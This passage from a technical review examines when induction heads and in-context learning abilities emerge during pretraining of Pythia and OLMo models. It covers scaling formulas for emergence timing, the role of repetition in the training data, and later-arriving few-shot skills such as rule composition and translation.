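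The learning-rate warm-up makes the start look somewhat more sudden than it is, but it seems too weak to explain a rise of this size. Under a linear warm-up, the cumulative learning rate grows with the square of the number of steps, so it increases by a factor of 3.8 between steps 512 and 1,000. If the score had grown in proportion, it would have roughly quadrupled. The rest of the rise suggests the kind of mutual speeding-up that Singh and colleagues describe, although the curve alone can't prove that the cause is the same. A direct test would require clamping parts of the circuit during the pretraining of a Pythia model, which nobody has done.

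The circuit is not complete at step 1,000. In Pythia 1B, the strongest head at that step is about 70% as selective as the strongest head at the end of training. Xu also counts heads whose induction selectivity is above chance, a much lower threshold than the 50 times chance required to be part of the circuit. There are 20 such heads at step 1,000, 33 at step 5,000 and between 33 and 43 after that. So the first strong heads appear within 488 steps, and weaker ones keep appearing for several thousand more.

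In Pythia models up to 1 billion parameters, induction heads appear suddenly, as they do in toy models, in the sense that they form within a few hundred steps, much faster than the pace of training as a whole would suggest. The change is also fast in small runs that were saved more often, by Olsson and colleagues every 50 steps and by Aoyama and colleagues at 30 points within the first billion tokens. A sudden change in this sense need not be discontinuous, since each component of the toy circuit that Singh and colleagues analyzed developed smoothly.

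The evidence is weaker for larger models and other model families. Up to 2.8 billion parameters, the date from Tigges and colleagues matches, but their method can't time the start closely. At 13 billion parameters, the only evidence is from Olsson and colleagues' widely spaced checkpoints. In the OLMo family, the early re-run of OLMo 2 1B has a checkpoint every 2.1 billion tokens from step 1,000 on. These checkpoints are too far apart to time a jump of 488 steps, but they would show whether induction heads start to form in OLMo models at about 2 billion tokens, as they do in Pythia, or nearer to 10 billion.

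## What decides when induction heads form?

Pythia models of different sizes start to form induction heads at about the same point in training, so something other than size must determine the timing. Toy experiments suggest it may depend on how repetitive the training data are and how much text the model processes at once.

### What toy experiments predict

Natural text is bursty. Most documents never mention Zorbel Quint, but one that does may mention the name twenty times. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether this pattern leads models to develop ICL. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Each of about 1,600 character classes kept its label throughout training, so a model could answer either from the prompt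 or from its weights. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times. A second class also appeared three times, so that copying the most common label wouldn't work. The other sequences contained random characters.

To measure ICL, Chan and colleagues tested models on characters from unseen classes, with labels that changed from prompt to prompt. Few-shot accuracy rose with the share of bursty sequences in training and with the number of classes, which went from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 (made by rotating and flipping the images). ICL required both burstiness and a large number of classes. Accuracy also rose when each class had several possible labels and when the images within a class varied more. In these runs, burstiness, extra classes and extra variation improved ICL but weakened in-weights learning.

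The exception was data in which a few classes were very common and most were rare. In natural text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. When the character classes followed Zipf's law, the models memorised the most common classes and could still use the prompt for new ones.

These experiments are mainly about whether ICL develops. For the timing, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, start from a very simple model. It reads L random vectors with d components each, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model has to learn both the transformation and which position to attend to. At first its attention is uniform, so only 1/L of what it reads is relevant and it learns the transformation slowly. Until the transformation is partly right, nothing favours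 attending to the last position. Early in training the two develop as

dw/dt = (1 + a)/(L√d),  da/dt = w/(L√d),

where w is progress on the transformation and a is the last position's advantage in attention score. Both start at zero and each speeds up the other. The time the model needs to leave the initial plateau is about

½ · L√d · ln(εL√d),

where ε is the fractional fall in the loss that counts as leaving. Longer sequences therefore mean a longer wait. If the relevant vector appears k times in the sequence, it gets k times as much attention from the start, and the wait is about k times shorter.

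Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on a task that an induction head solves. The model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to give that key's value. The training time needed to reach 5% accuracy grew as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79 and the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Doubling the vocabulary thus multiplied the time by 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplied it by 4.8. The researchers suggest that the exponent for the number of pairs is so high because two attention layers have to become selective together.

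Repeating the queried key within the prompt made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and making two keys more common across the whole training set made it appear up to twice as soon. But with too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as giving the most frequent value, that fail when nothing repeats.

If pretraining behaves like these tasks, induction heads should form earlier in repetitive text and later with long contexts.

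### A formula for real text

Aoyama and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text from the CC100 dataset. Most of their models were two-layer versions of GPT-2 with 50 million parameters. They varied context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens while holding batch size at 16 sequences, and varied batch size from 4 to 512 sequences while holding context length at 1,024 tokens. They also trained seven configurations each at 125 and 350 million parameters, and added six Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

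For each model, they took the best prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three joined straight lines to the curve: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The first bend is the emergence point. Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never formed induction heads by this test, which left 35 models. A regression on these gave

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where U is the number of weight updates before the emergence point, B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the context length in tokens, and T = e^13.26, or about 574,000. Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of training tokens is

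N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

Doubling the batch cuts updates by 23% but raises tokens by 55%. Doubling the context cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%.

In pretraining, induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer, which seems to contradict the toy result. Aoyama and colleagues attribute this to the difference in tasks. A longer context in pretraining gives the model more predictions to learn from in each update and more repeated pairs of tokens, but it also makes the right token harder to find among more wrong ones. The task of Zucchet and colleagues has only one answer per sequence, so extra pairs make it harder without giving the model more to learn from.

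The formula's predictions correlate with the observed token counts at r = .986. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy, because B × C multiplies both sides of the comparison and varies about 4,000-fold among the models. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. Aoyama and colleagues did this five times, leaving out a fifth of the models each time, and the formula still explained 77% to 93% of the variance with only two inputs.

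They also trained six configurations from three random starts each. The table converts the average emergence points to tokens, assuming the reported values are base-10 logarithms, and compares them with the formula.

| Batch size | Context length | Observed (million tokens) | Formula (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 21 | 16 |
| 16 | 256 | 28 | 27 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 53 | 46 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 94 | 60 |
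| 128 | 1,024 | 127 | 170 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 426 | 407 |

The random starts make little difference, with a standard deviation of at most about 16%, so chance does not explain the formula's larger errors. The largest is at the longest context, where going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of updates by 35% but cut it by only 11%. Aoyama and colleagues also saw signs of this in runs with 128 sequences per batch and contexts up to 4,096 tokens, where the heads may even have formed later as the context grew. They suspect that the benefits of a longer context level off while finding the right token keeps getting harder. In that case the formula would hold only for shorter contexts.

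Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads form. When Aoyama and colleagues added it to the regression, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. This rules out a strong effect but not a moderate one, since a model 100 times larger could still need anywhere from 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates. All the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from Pythia, whose nearest checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so induction heads could form almost twice as late in one model as in another and appear to form at the same step. The models range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140. That is slightly over two orders of magnitude, though the paper describes it as more than three.

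### Date and steepness are separate

Aoyama and colleagues call a change in the emergence point "shifting" and a change in the steepness of the rise after it "slanting". Changing the batch size shifted the emergence point but had no clear effect on the steepness. Shortening the context delayed emergence and slowed the rise.

They suspected that the rise was slower because a short context contains fewer repeated pairs. To test this, they kept the batch size and context length fixed and selected training text so that between 30% and 100% of the chunks contained at least one repeated pair. At 30%, no induction heads formed. From 40% upwards, more repetition made the rise steeper and the final heads stronger, but did not significantly change when the heads formed.

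This differs from the toy tasks, where repetition made induction heads form earlier, but the evidence for the difference is weak. Only seven models remained in the comparison, so only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. The correlation between repetition and the date of formation was −0.64, which is in the direction the toy tasks predict but not significant (p = .12).

### How much repetition is enough?

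Two numbers describe how useful induction is on a text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat and the cat slept", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. The second "the" is followed by "cat" again, but the second "cat" is followed by "slept" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 1/2.

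Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC100, imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence, and trained 60 models on different combinations. Induction heads formed on one side of a fairly clear boundary, which they summarise as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

On this curve, the fitted best prefix-matching score is 0.5. The reliability has to be about 89% if 1% of tokens are repeats, 37% if 10% are, and 20% if half are. Reliability matters more than frequency. With a frequency of 10%, heads formed at every reliability from 30% up, but with a reliability of 10%, they didn't form at any frequency.

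The boundary does not hold for natural text. In 64-token stretches of CC100, about 17% of tokens are repeats and only 7% of these are reliable, while the formula for the boundary requires about 30%. Yet models trained on CC100 with a 64-token context did form induction heads. A likely reason is that every token in the artificial text has the same chance of repeating reliably. In natural text, the word after a repeated "the" is hard to predict, but a repeated "Zorbel" is almost always followed by "Quint", and the average can be low even when there are many such reliable cases. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how realistic their uniform rate is.

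A final set of experiments used text generated from fully artificial rules with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The experiments varied three properties of the text: whether the next token depended on the current one, whether tokens fell into categories with similar continuations, as nouns and verbs do, and whether the overall token frequencies followed a Zipfian, uniform or bell-shaped distribution.

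With frequency and reliability both at 10%, no combination of the other properties produced induction heads. With both at 90%, heads formed whenever the next token depended on the current one, whatever the other properties. At 10% frequency and 30% reliability, they formed only in text that had this dependence, the categories and a Zipfian distribution. So a Zipfian distribution seems to help induction heads form only when repetition is barely sufficient. In the character task of Chan and colleagues, a more skewed distribution weakened ICL but let in-weights learning develop alongside it.

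When the next token didn't depend on the current one but repetition was very high, no head had a high prefix-matching score, yet by other measures the models did continue repeated pairs. This remains unexplained, though the models may have used another mechanism that the prefix-matching score wouldn't detect.

### Earlier heads do not mean a better model

Aoyama and colleagues also compared when induction heads emerged with each model's loss after 1 billion tokens. They tested all models on 64-token texts so that those with longer contexts had no advantage. As the batch grew from 4 to 512 sequences, the heads formed after fewer updates. The final loss improved up to a batch of 64 and then got worse. Loss followed a similar pattern as context length increased, first falling and then rising.

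The batch size probably explains both trends. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch makes the direction of each update more accurate but allows fewer updates. Beyond some batch size, the harm from having fewer updates outweighs the benefit of greater accuracy. These results don't show that the time at which induction heads form itself affects the final loss.

### Dates for Pythia, Olsson and OLMo

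For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives

N = 574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens,

or step 390, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. This isn't an independent prediction, because six of the 35 models behind the formula are Pythia models. But the refits on the six configurations in the table used no Pythia models, and their average exponents give step 328, in the same interval.

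Both dates look somewhat early, because the best prefix-matching score in the five Pythia models of *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* was still near zero at step 512. Similar formulas that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to three other measures of induction give dates between step 324 and step 451, which also look early.

Pythia also gives some reason to doubt that repetition has much effect on when induction heads form in pretraining. Its training text, the Pile, is far more repetitive than CC100. In stretches of 2,048 tokens, about 70% of the Pile's tokens are repeats, and about half of those repeats are reliable. In CC100, about half of the tokens are repeats, and about a sixth of those are reliable. If repetition had the same effect as in toy tasks, Pythia's induction heads should form well before the time predicted mostly from CC100 models, but if anything they form later.

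Olsson and colleagues' published settings allow a harder test of the formula, because it was not fitted to their models. Their context was 8,192 tokens, and the training totals imply about 1.05 million tokens per step, or 128 sequences. The formula predicts the change at 0.37 billion tokens, or step 357. They report it at 1 to 3 billion tokens in their small models, so the prediction is too early by a factor of about 3 to 8. The formula also cannot explain why they give a later window, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, for their models in general, because the small and large models had the same context and, for the first 2.15 billion tokens, the same batch size.

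This does not clearly refute the formula. A context of 8,192 tokens is four times the longest one used to derive it, and the formula's misses at 2,048 tokens suggest that it fails at longer contexts. Olsson and colleagues also defined their window by how fast the in-context learning score changed, which may give a later time than the first bend in a prefix-matching curve.

The learning rate may also matter, and the formula has no term for it. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained finished their warm-up after 10 million tokens, before the earliest date in the table. In Pythia and in the models of Olsson and colleagues, the heads form while the learning rate is still rising, so each update changes the weights less. A rough correction assumes that the date depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, and that the warm-up lasts about 1,430 steps in both cases. The predicted date for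 Pythia then moves to around step 1,050, which is slightly too late. For the models of Olsson and colleagues, it moves to around step 1,010, or 1.1 billion tokens, which is near the start of their window. These results suggest that the learning rate matters, but only training runs with different warm-ups could confirm it.

Even where the formula's date is right, it marks only when induction heads begin to form. Two runs with the same batch size and context length but different amounts of repetition in their data would get the same date, but their heads could finish forming at quite different times.

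The OLMo checkpoints start too late to confirm the formula. OLMo 1B's first checkpoint after the start of training is at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. If the context is 4,096 tokens, each batch holds 512 sequences, and the formula predicts that induction heads form at 0.69 billion tokens, or step 329. Any context length from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens gives a prediction between 0.58 and 0.97 billion. Aoyama and colleagues put the first OLMo checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, which implies batches twice as large, but the formula still predicts formation by 1.5 billion.

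An early OLMo checkpoint could still be evidence against the formula if it contained no induction heads. The later of Xu's two conflicting dates for OLMo 1B, about 10 billion tokens, would imply that an early checkpoint has none. If the formula's error is as large for OLMo as for the models of Olsson and colleagues, the heads would start to form at roughly 2 to 5.5 billion tokens. The early re-run of OLMo 2 1B has checkpoints in that range.

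## Does few-shot ability arrive together with induction heads?

Many few-shot tasks ask for an answer that isn't in the prompt. In toy models and in public checkpoints, accuracy on these tasks mostly rises later than copying does, in some cases after more than a hundred times as many tokens. Induction heads can only copy, so they can't supply such answers. For example, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the fourth translation isn't there to copy. The delay suggests that no single early change in training gives models all of ICL.

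### Toy tasks that copying can't solve

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) changed the usual toy task so that copying an answer from the prompt doesn't work. Each prompt contains labelled items from one of several tasks, and the model has to infer the task to label a new item. Their small transformer learned this in several phases, each with its own circuit. At first it answered from the new item alone. Then it began to use the labels in the examples, without matching them to their items. It used complete pairs of items and labels only in the last phase.

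In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that what looks like one task involves two separately learned abilities. They trained a 2.4-million-parameter model on the paths of points moving through five-dimensional space. Each path follows its own fixed rule, a random rotation or reflection that takes each point to the next. Each training sequence mixes segments from several paths, with a label at the start and end of each segment. Labels change from sequence to sequence, so the model has to learn from the context which label belongs to which path. When a label reappears, the model should continue that path from where it stopped.

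To predict the first point after a returning label, the model has to use the label. Later points are easier to predict because the first point shows which path has resumed. The model learned to continue a resumed path long before it learned to resume one from its label. With five paths in the context, the error on the first point stayed flat for about 25 million training sequences, even as predictions of later points improved, and then dropped sharply. With only one earlier path, and so no need to select among paths, the drop came at about 15 million.

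Daniels and colleagues then gave the trained model a wrong label. It mispredicted the first point, but its later predictions hardly changed. They also made all the paths resume at the same point, so that the label was the only clue to the next point. The later predictions became much worse, even though the label still identified the path. Out of 32,936 connections, a search found 200 behind the prediction of the first point and 40 behind the prediction of the second, with no overlap. That search used only one arrangement of the test data, so the experiments with altered labels and paths are stronger evidence.

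### Copying in Pythia

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used six tasks to test Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including checkpoints from throughout training. They gave each model 1,000 examples per task and counted a response as correct if the right answer was the model's most probable next token.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result in Pythia 12B |
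|---|---|---|
| Copying | Continue a pattern of random tokens seen earlier in the prompt | 98–100% |
| Copying with gaps | The same, with different random tokens inserted into the pattern each time | 65–84% with gaps of 5 or 10 tokens |
| Word content | Give the label that goes with a particular token hidden in a string | 99% with no distracting tokens, 67% with ten |
| Word index | Return the token at a fixed place in a list of four | 22% for the second place, 90% for the last |
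| Translation | Translate a common word after seeing examples | Improves gradually during training |
| Counterfactual | Name a country's capital after being told that two countries swap capitals | Fluctuates heavily during training |

The ability to copy appears at the same time as induction heads. In the 12B model, copying accuracy is close to zero at every checkpoint up to step 512 and clearly above zero at step 1,000. The log probability of the correct token also jumps between these two checkpoints, after a period of decline, so the change doesn't look abrupt just because accuracy is an all-or-nothing measure. It may still look abrupt because the checkpoints are far apart, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture that this is the phase change Olsson and colleagues saw.

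A model can have induction heads and still copy unreliably. Pythia 70M forms induction heads, according to Aoyama and colleagues' test, but at the end of training it completes only 2 to 7% of the patterns. Pythia 160M completes about half, and every model with 410 million parameters or more completes at least 93%.

How accurately a model copies a pattern also depends on how common the pattern's tokens are. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, built its vocabulary by adding the most common character sequences first, so a token's place in the vocabulary roughly indicates how common it is. Niu and colleagues divided the vocabulary into blocks of 1,000 tokens and built patterns from each block. In models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy was 98.6 to 99.9% on patterns of common whole words and lower on patterns from any of the blocks. The correlation between accuracy and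 place in the vocabulary was about −0.7 in the 1.4B and 6.9B models and −0.76 in the 12B model. It was strongest when copying first appeared, at about −0.95 around step 1,000, and settled near −0.7 by step 20,000, so models learn to copy rare tokens later and remain less accurate on them.

Niu and colleagues take this to refute Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads continue a pattern whatever its tokens are. The result does rule out a perfectly general copying rule in these models, but it doesn't show that some other mechanism does the copying, since an induction head would also be worse at matching tokens whose internal representations have had little training. The blocks also contain word fragments, which may explain part of the difference from whole words.

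The gaps task also suggests that copying in a trained model involves more than the basic induction rule. The inserted tokens differ between the two occurrences of the pattern, but the same token comes immediately before the answer both times. A head that matched only on that token would do equally well with or without gaps. But for ten-token patterns, the 12B model's accuracy falls from 99.9% without a gap to 84.4% with a five-token gap and 70.7% with a ten-token gap. The model must be using more of the preceding text, which fits Adam Scherlis's finding that a rule matching on two tokens describes induction heads better than a rule matching on one.

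### Labelling rules and translation

In the word-content task, a minimal version of few-shot classification, the model might have to learn that strings containing "ids" get the label "gluten" and strings containing "crane" get another label. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy, so Pythia 12B's 67% with ten distractors is modest. In the word-index task, picking a token from the list at random gives 25%. The model does about that well on the second and third positions, better on the first, and much better on the last. So even at the end of training, Pythia 12B copies almost perfectly but fails to learn some very simple rules from examples.

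More training doesn't seem to remove these differences. When Niu and colleagues varied the difficulty of the word-content and gaps tasks, performance on the easy and hard versions rose and fell at the same checkpoints, but it stayed lower on the hard versions.

Translation accuracy, unlike copying accuracy, doesn't jump between steps 512 and 1,000. It keeps rising far into Pythia's training. Because the model, data and checkpoints are the same, the learning-rate schedule can't explain why only copying jumps. A limited vocabulary might explain it. At step 1,000 Pythia has trained on only 2.1 billion tokens, most of them English, and may not yet have learned the German word for "dog". It would then fail to translate the word even if it had inferred the task from the examples.

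Niu and colleagues call this development predictable because a formula relates model size to the best translation accuracy that each model reaches. The formula predicts differences across model sizes, but not when in training the ability arrives. As printed, it also has a negative coefficient, which would make larger models worse, so it probably lacks a term or has the wrong sign. Development on the counterfactual task is harder to call predictable, since accuracy fluctuates so much that Niu and colleagues smoothed the curve before plotting it.

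Daniels and colleagues separated the ability to translate from the ability to infer the task from examples. They gave checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B two English–Spanish examples and a new English text to translate. When the labels were "X:" and "Y:", the model's accuracy on the first token of the translation was low until about step 50,000, or roughly 210 billion tokens, and then jumped. When the labels were "English:" and "Spanish:", accuracy on the first token was much higher and matched accuracy on the second token. The model could therefore already translate before the jump, but it couldn't infer from two examples that it should. This is task recognition, the identification of a task the model can already do. The experiment doesn't test whether the model could learn a new task.

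With the uninformative labels, accuracy on the second token was higher than on the first and rose more gradually, as in the toy task. In both settings, the first token makes the rest of the answer easier to predict. For example, the first piece of a Spanish word shows that the answer is in Spanish, and the model can often complete the word from memory.

The jump in translation accuracy needs closer measurement. Each point on the curve comes from 100 prompts, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Daniels and colleagues also report only accuracy, which can make a steady rise in probability look like a jump. But these limitations are unlikely to explain why the jump comes so late. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that OLMo 2 7B could copy a repeated label by 42 billion tokens, a fifth of the way to the jump.

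### Is there one internal change behind all of these tasks?

Niu and colleagues looked for an internal change common to their six tasks. They split the readout matrix of Pythia 12B into 5,120 perpendicular directions. At each checkpoint, they measured how much each direction contributes by itself to the score of the correct answer, given the model's final internal state. For every task, the strongest contribution peaks around step 1,000 and then declines. The number of directions that contribute more than 0.2 peaks around step 20,000, then falls slowly and levels off above zero. They suggest that these curves track the model's general ability to learn in context.

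However, the strongest contribution peaks around step 1,000 even for translation, which the model learns much later, so the timing of the peak is a poor guide to when an ability appears. The contribution also depends on the readout matrix, which He and colleagues found is reorganising at about that time in other Pythia models. The early peak may therefore come from the readout's own development, so it is weak evidence that all six tasks rely on a shared change.

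Some attention heads produce a compact code for the task that the examples illustrate, such as "give the opposite", instead of pointing to a token to copy. Researchers call this code a function vector and the heads function-vector heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with induction heads by switching heads off in 12 language models, and found that few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

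Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change their role later in training. So induction heads could matter for few-shot learning even if a finished model hardly uses them for it. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. The order of events fits this, but it would also fit if training simply reused heads that already attended to useful positions. Researchers could test between these explanations by making induction heads form earlier, as Olsson and colleagues did in two-layer models, and checking whether function-vector heads also form earlier.

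The change of role is another source of turnover among induction heads, besides the changes that Xu recorded.

### Combining rules given in the prompt

Copying can also produce a wrong answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying a similar example and following the rules in the prompt lead to different answers. A shortened prompt in their format, with newly invented words, looks like this:

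```
big dref = dref-ka
small plon = plon-lo
one skeb = skeb-um
many trag = trag-ti
small one vim = vim-lo-um
small many jorp = jorp-lo-ti
big one clat = clat-ka-um
big many hesk =
```

The first four lines give the endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". The next three show three of the four combinations, and the model has to complete the fourth on the last line. The right answer is "hesk-ka-ti". A model that copies the endings of the closest example, "big one", will write "hesk-ka-um". The real prompts have two lines of each type in random order, and the words and endings change every time.

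Yang and colleagues measure the model's preference between the two answers as

m = ln p(hesk-ka-ti) − ln p(hesk-ka-um),

which is positive when the model favours the right one. To find out what drives the preference, they stop the answer position from attending to certain tokens, which otherwise stay in the prompt. They do this once for the ending "um" in the closest example and once for the requested value, the word "many" in the last line. They then compute

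D = |change in m from blocking the closest ending| − |change in m from blocking the requested value|,

averaged over prompts. If D is positive, the closest example has more control over the answer. If it is negative, the requested value does.

Blocking can reverse a model's preference. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the closest ending moves m from −2.1 to +2.6. In Qwen3-8B, a more recent model from Alibaba, blocking the requested value moves m from +8.9 to −1.5.

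All five Pythia models that Yang and colleagues tested, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, prefer the copied answer at the end of training. They do use the question, but they mostly fail to build combinations that the prompt hasn't shown. When the researchers replaced the internal state at the requested value with the state for the other value, Pythia models gave the combination matching the other value on 59 to 69% of prompts if the prompt had already shown that combination, and on at most 8% if it had not.

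Induction heads seem to be part of the obstacle. Yang and colleagues disabled the 16 strongest in Pythia 1.4B at step 4,000 by replacing their outputs at the answer position with outputs from other prompts. When given the first part of the answer, the model then chose the right next ending on 36% of prompts, up from 2%. But removing the tendency to copy wasn't enough to make the model combine the rules. When it had to write the whole answer, it got the unseen combination right on only 7% of prompts, up from 3%, and it became much worse at writing combinations that the prompt did show.

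### When OLMo 2 learns to combine rules

OLMo 2 7B does learn the task, but over trillions of tokens. Up to 336 billion tokens, the closest ending affects its answer more than the requested value does. By the next measured checkpoint, at 630 billion, the requested value has the larger effect. Yang and colleagues also measure how often the model ranks the right answer first among the four possible pairs of endings, where chance is 25%. A curve fitted to this accuracy passes chance at 1.46 trillion tokens, or 1.79 trillion on a fresh set of prompts. When the model has to write the answer without being given choices, it doesn't reach even 15% success until about 3.6 trillion tokens.

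The delay between the change of control and the rise in accuracy partly reflects how the two are measured. D compares the right answer with one wrong answer, while accuracy requires the right answer to beat three. All three wrong answers use a pair of endings shown in the prompt, and the right answer doesn't, so a model that tends to repeat pairs it has seen will score below chance (25%). When the requested value takes control, the right and copied answers already have similar probabilities, but accuracy is still below chance. During the next trillion tokens, the model also has to stop preferring the other two pairs.

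The dates also depend heavily on the form of the task. With short codes, OLMo 2 7B rises above chance at about 143 billion tokens, ten times earlier than with words and endings. Control passes to the requested value at 168 billion tokens, too close to tell which change came first. So the model can combine two rules from a prompt long before 1.46 trillion tokens, at least when the rules concern codes.

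Results from other models give mixed support for this order. Yang and colleagues screened sixteen more released models. Four ranked the right answer first on at least half of the prompts, eleven did poorly, and one fell in between. They also followed seventeen training runs, and seven ended above chance. Only three of those seven meet all the study's criteria for the expected order: OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text. In OLMo 2 13B, control switches back and forth before it settles. In an older 7B OLMo model, it settles only after accuracy has passed chance. Marin 8B had already passed both points by its first public checkpoint. No run that ended below chance had a lasting change of control.

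Pythia may have failed because its training stopped too early, at 300 billion tokens. At that point in OLMo 2 7B's training, the closest example still controlled its answers. But long training isn't enough by itself, since OLMoE never made the change in 5 trillion tokens, and neither did OLMo 2 1B in its main stage of training.

How a model is trained makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, in batches of 32 prompts. Accuracy rose above chance after 10 or 20 steps and passed 90% by step 50, after at most 1,600 prompts. The requested value began to control the model's answer at step 20, at the same time as accuracy rose or slightly after, although the researchers had predicted that this change would come first, as in pretraining.

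Yang and colleagues found a similar result in SmolLM2 1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face. They continued its pretraining with 3% of the text replaced by documents that define endings and then use them. After 50 million tokens, the model wrote the unseen combination on 56% of prompts. Ordinary documents containing definitions had no such effect. The ability therefore probably develops slowly in pretraining more because this use of a prompt rarely helps predict ordinary text than because the necessary circuit is hard to build. If so, the order in which abilities appear may depend on the training text.

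### The late rise in retrieval heads

The number of retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B also rises late in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* looks for these heads by hiding a random five-character passphrase in a long text and asking the model for it at the end. A head counts as a retrieval head if its strongest attention at the answer position falls on the passphrase in more than 10% of samples. In a series of 45 checkpoints, the steep rise mentioned earlier begins at 2.01 trillion tokens and takes the count from about 100 of the model's 1,024 heads to between 300 and 449. The count briefly drops back to 112 at step 700,000.

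The retrieval heads in Cengizhan Bayram's study do a job similar to that of induction heads, but Bayram does not claim they are the same heads. A retrieval head has to find the passage that answers a question, and that passage need not contain the current token.

The rise probably isn't when the model learns to retrieve. About 100 heads already pass the test at the first checkpoint, at 84 billion tokens. The released version of OLMo 2 7B has only 87 by the same method, and it finds the passphrase every time. Switching off those 87 heads reduces its accuracy to zero, while switching off 87 random heads has no effect. So a model can retrieve perfectly with fewer such heads than OLMo 2 had before the rise. The released version had further training on different data, and the count varies with the length of the test texts, but neither clearly explains the fall from several hundred heads to 87.

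Bayram cautions that the rise comes from a single training run and that nobody has independently replicated the work. The detection method is also a substitute for a stricter one that scores heads while the model generates the answer. In OLMo 2, the two methods' scores have a rank correlation of 0.54.

### Does one phase change deliver in-context learning?

OLMo 2 7B is the best model for comparing these dates because several studies have used its checkpoints. In the table, the translation date comes from Daniels and colleagues, the retrieval date from Bayram, and the rest from Yang and colleagues. The percentages are the thresholds that define each date.

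| Tokens | Change in OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|
| 11B | Repeats the new word from the question (85%) |
| 76B | Gives the right ending for a single feature such as "big" (70%) |
| 143B | Ranks an unseen combination of codes first (25%, chance level) |
| about 210B | Recognises translation from two examples with uninformative labels |
| 224B | Writes a combination of endings that the prompt shows (50%) |
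| 336–630B | Requested value takes control from the closest example |
| 1,464B | Ranks an unseen combination of endings first (25%, chance level) |
| 2,014B | Number of retrieval heads begins to rise |
| 3,586B | Writes an unseen combination of endings (15%) |

The exact order is not very reliable, because the thresholds differ and some tasks are harder than others for reasons unrelated to ICL. But the dates span a factor of more than 300, so any choice of thresholds is unlikely to put them all in one short phase.

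The task in the first row, repeating a word, is the closest to what induction heads do. Pythia 1.4B reaches the same threshold at about step 2,040, or 4.3 billion tokens, soon after its induction heads form. OLMo 2 7B reaches it at 11 billion tokens, which is only about step 2,600 because its batches are twice as large. The task isn't pure induction, since the model also has to pick out the right position in the line. Still, the result suggests that basic copying develops early in OLMo 2 as well.

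Olsson and colleagues' claim is better supported for the measure they used. Their in-context learning score stays level after the early phase change, but few-shot abilities could still appear much later. The score is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, averaged over ordinary text. If both losses fall by the same amount, the score doesn't change, and an ability that matters for only a few tokens barely affects it. The score can even improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that switching off most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase measured ICL, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

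The early phase change therefore gives a model the ability to copy and most of its gain on that score, but not few-shot ability in general. Copying may well be a necessary first step. The best evidence is that some function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no experiment on a large model has tested whether copying is necessary by intervening in training. Few-shot abilities may also develop abruptly later in training. Translation from unlabelled examples seems to appear suddenly in OLMo 2 7B, at around 210 billion tokens. This looks more like the successive circuit changes in the toy model of Minegishi and colleagues than like one phase change followed by gradual improvement.

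## Do large runs have loss plateaus like those of toy runs?

The loss curves of large models mostly lack the plateaus and drops seen in toy runs, even though abilities such as translation from unlabelled examples can appear suddenly in large models. The average loss in pretraining falls fast at first and then ever more slowly, with no long flat stretch that ends in a drop. Two side effects of toy plateaus do appear in the first steps of Pythia and OLMo 2, but there they have a simpler possible explanation. The smooth average could still hide many small plateaus and drops, one for each thing the model learns.

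### Inside a toy plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on simple algorithmic tasks. In the main task, the model reads sixteen random numbers between 1 and 16 and writes sixteen outputs. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. If the numbers begin 5, 9, 14, the outputs begin 5, 14, 6.

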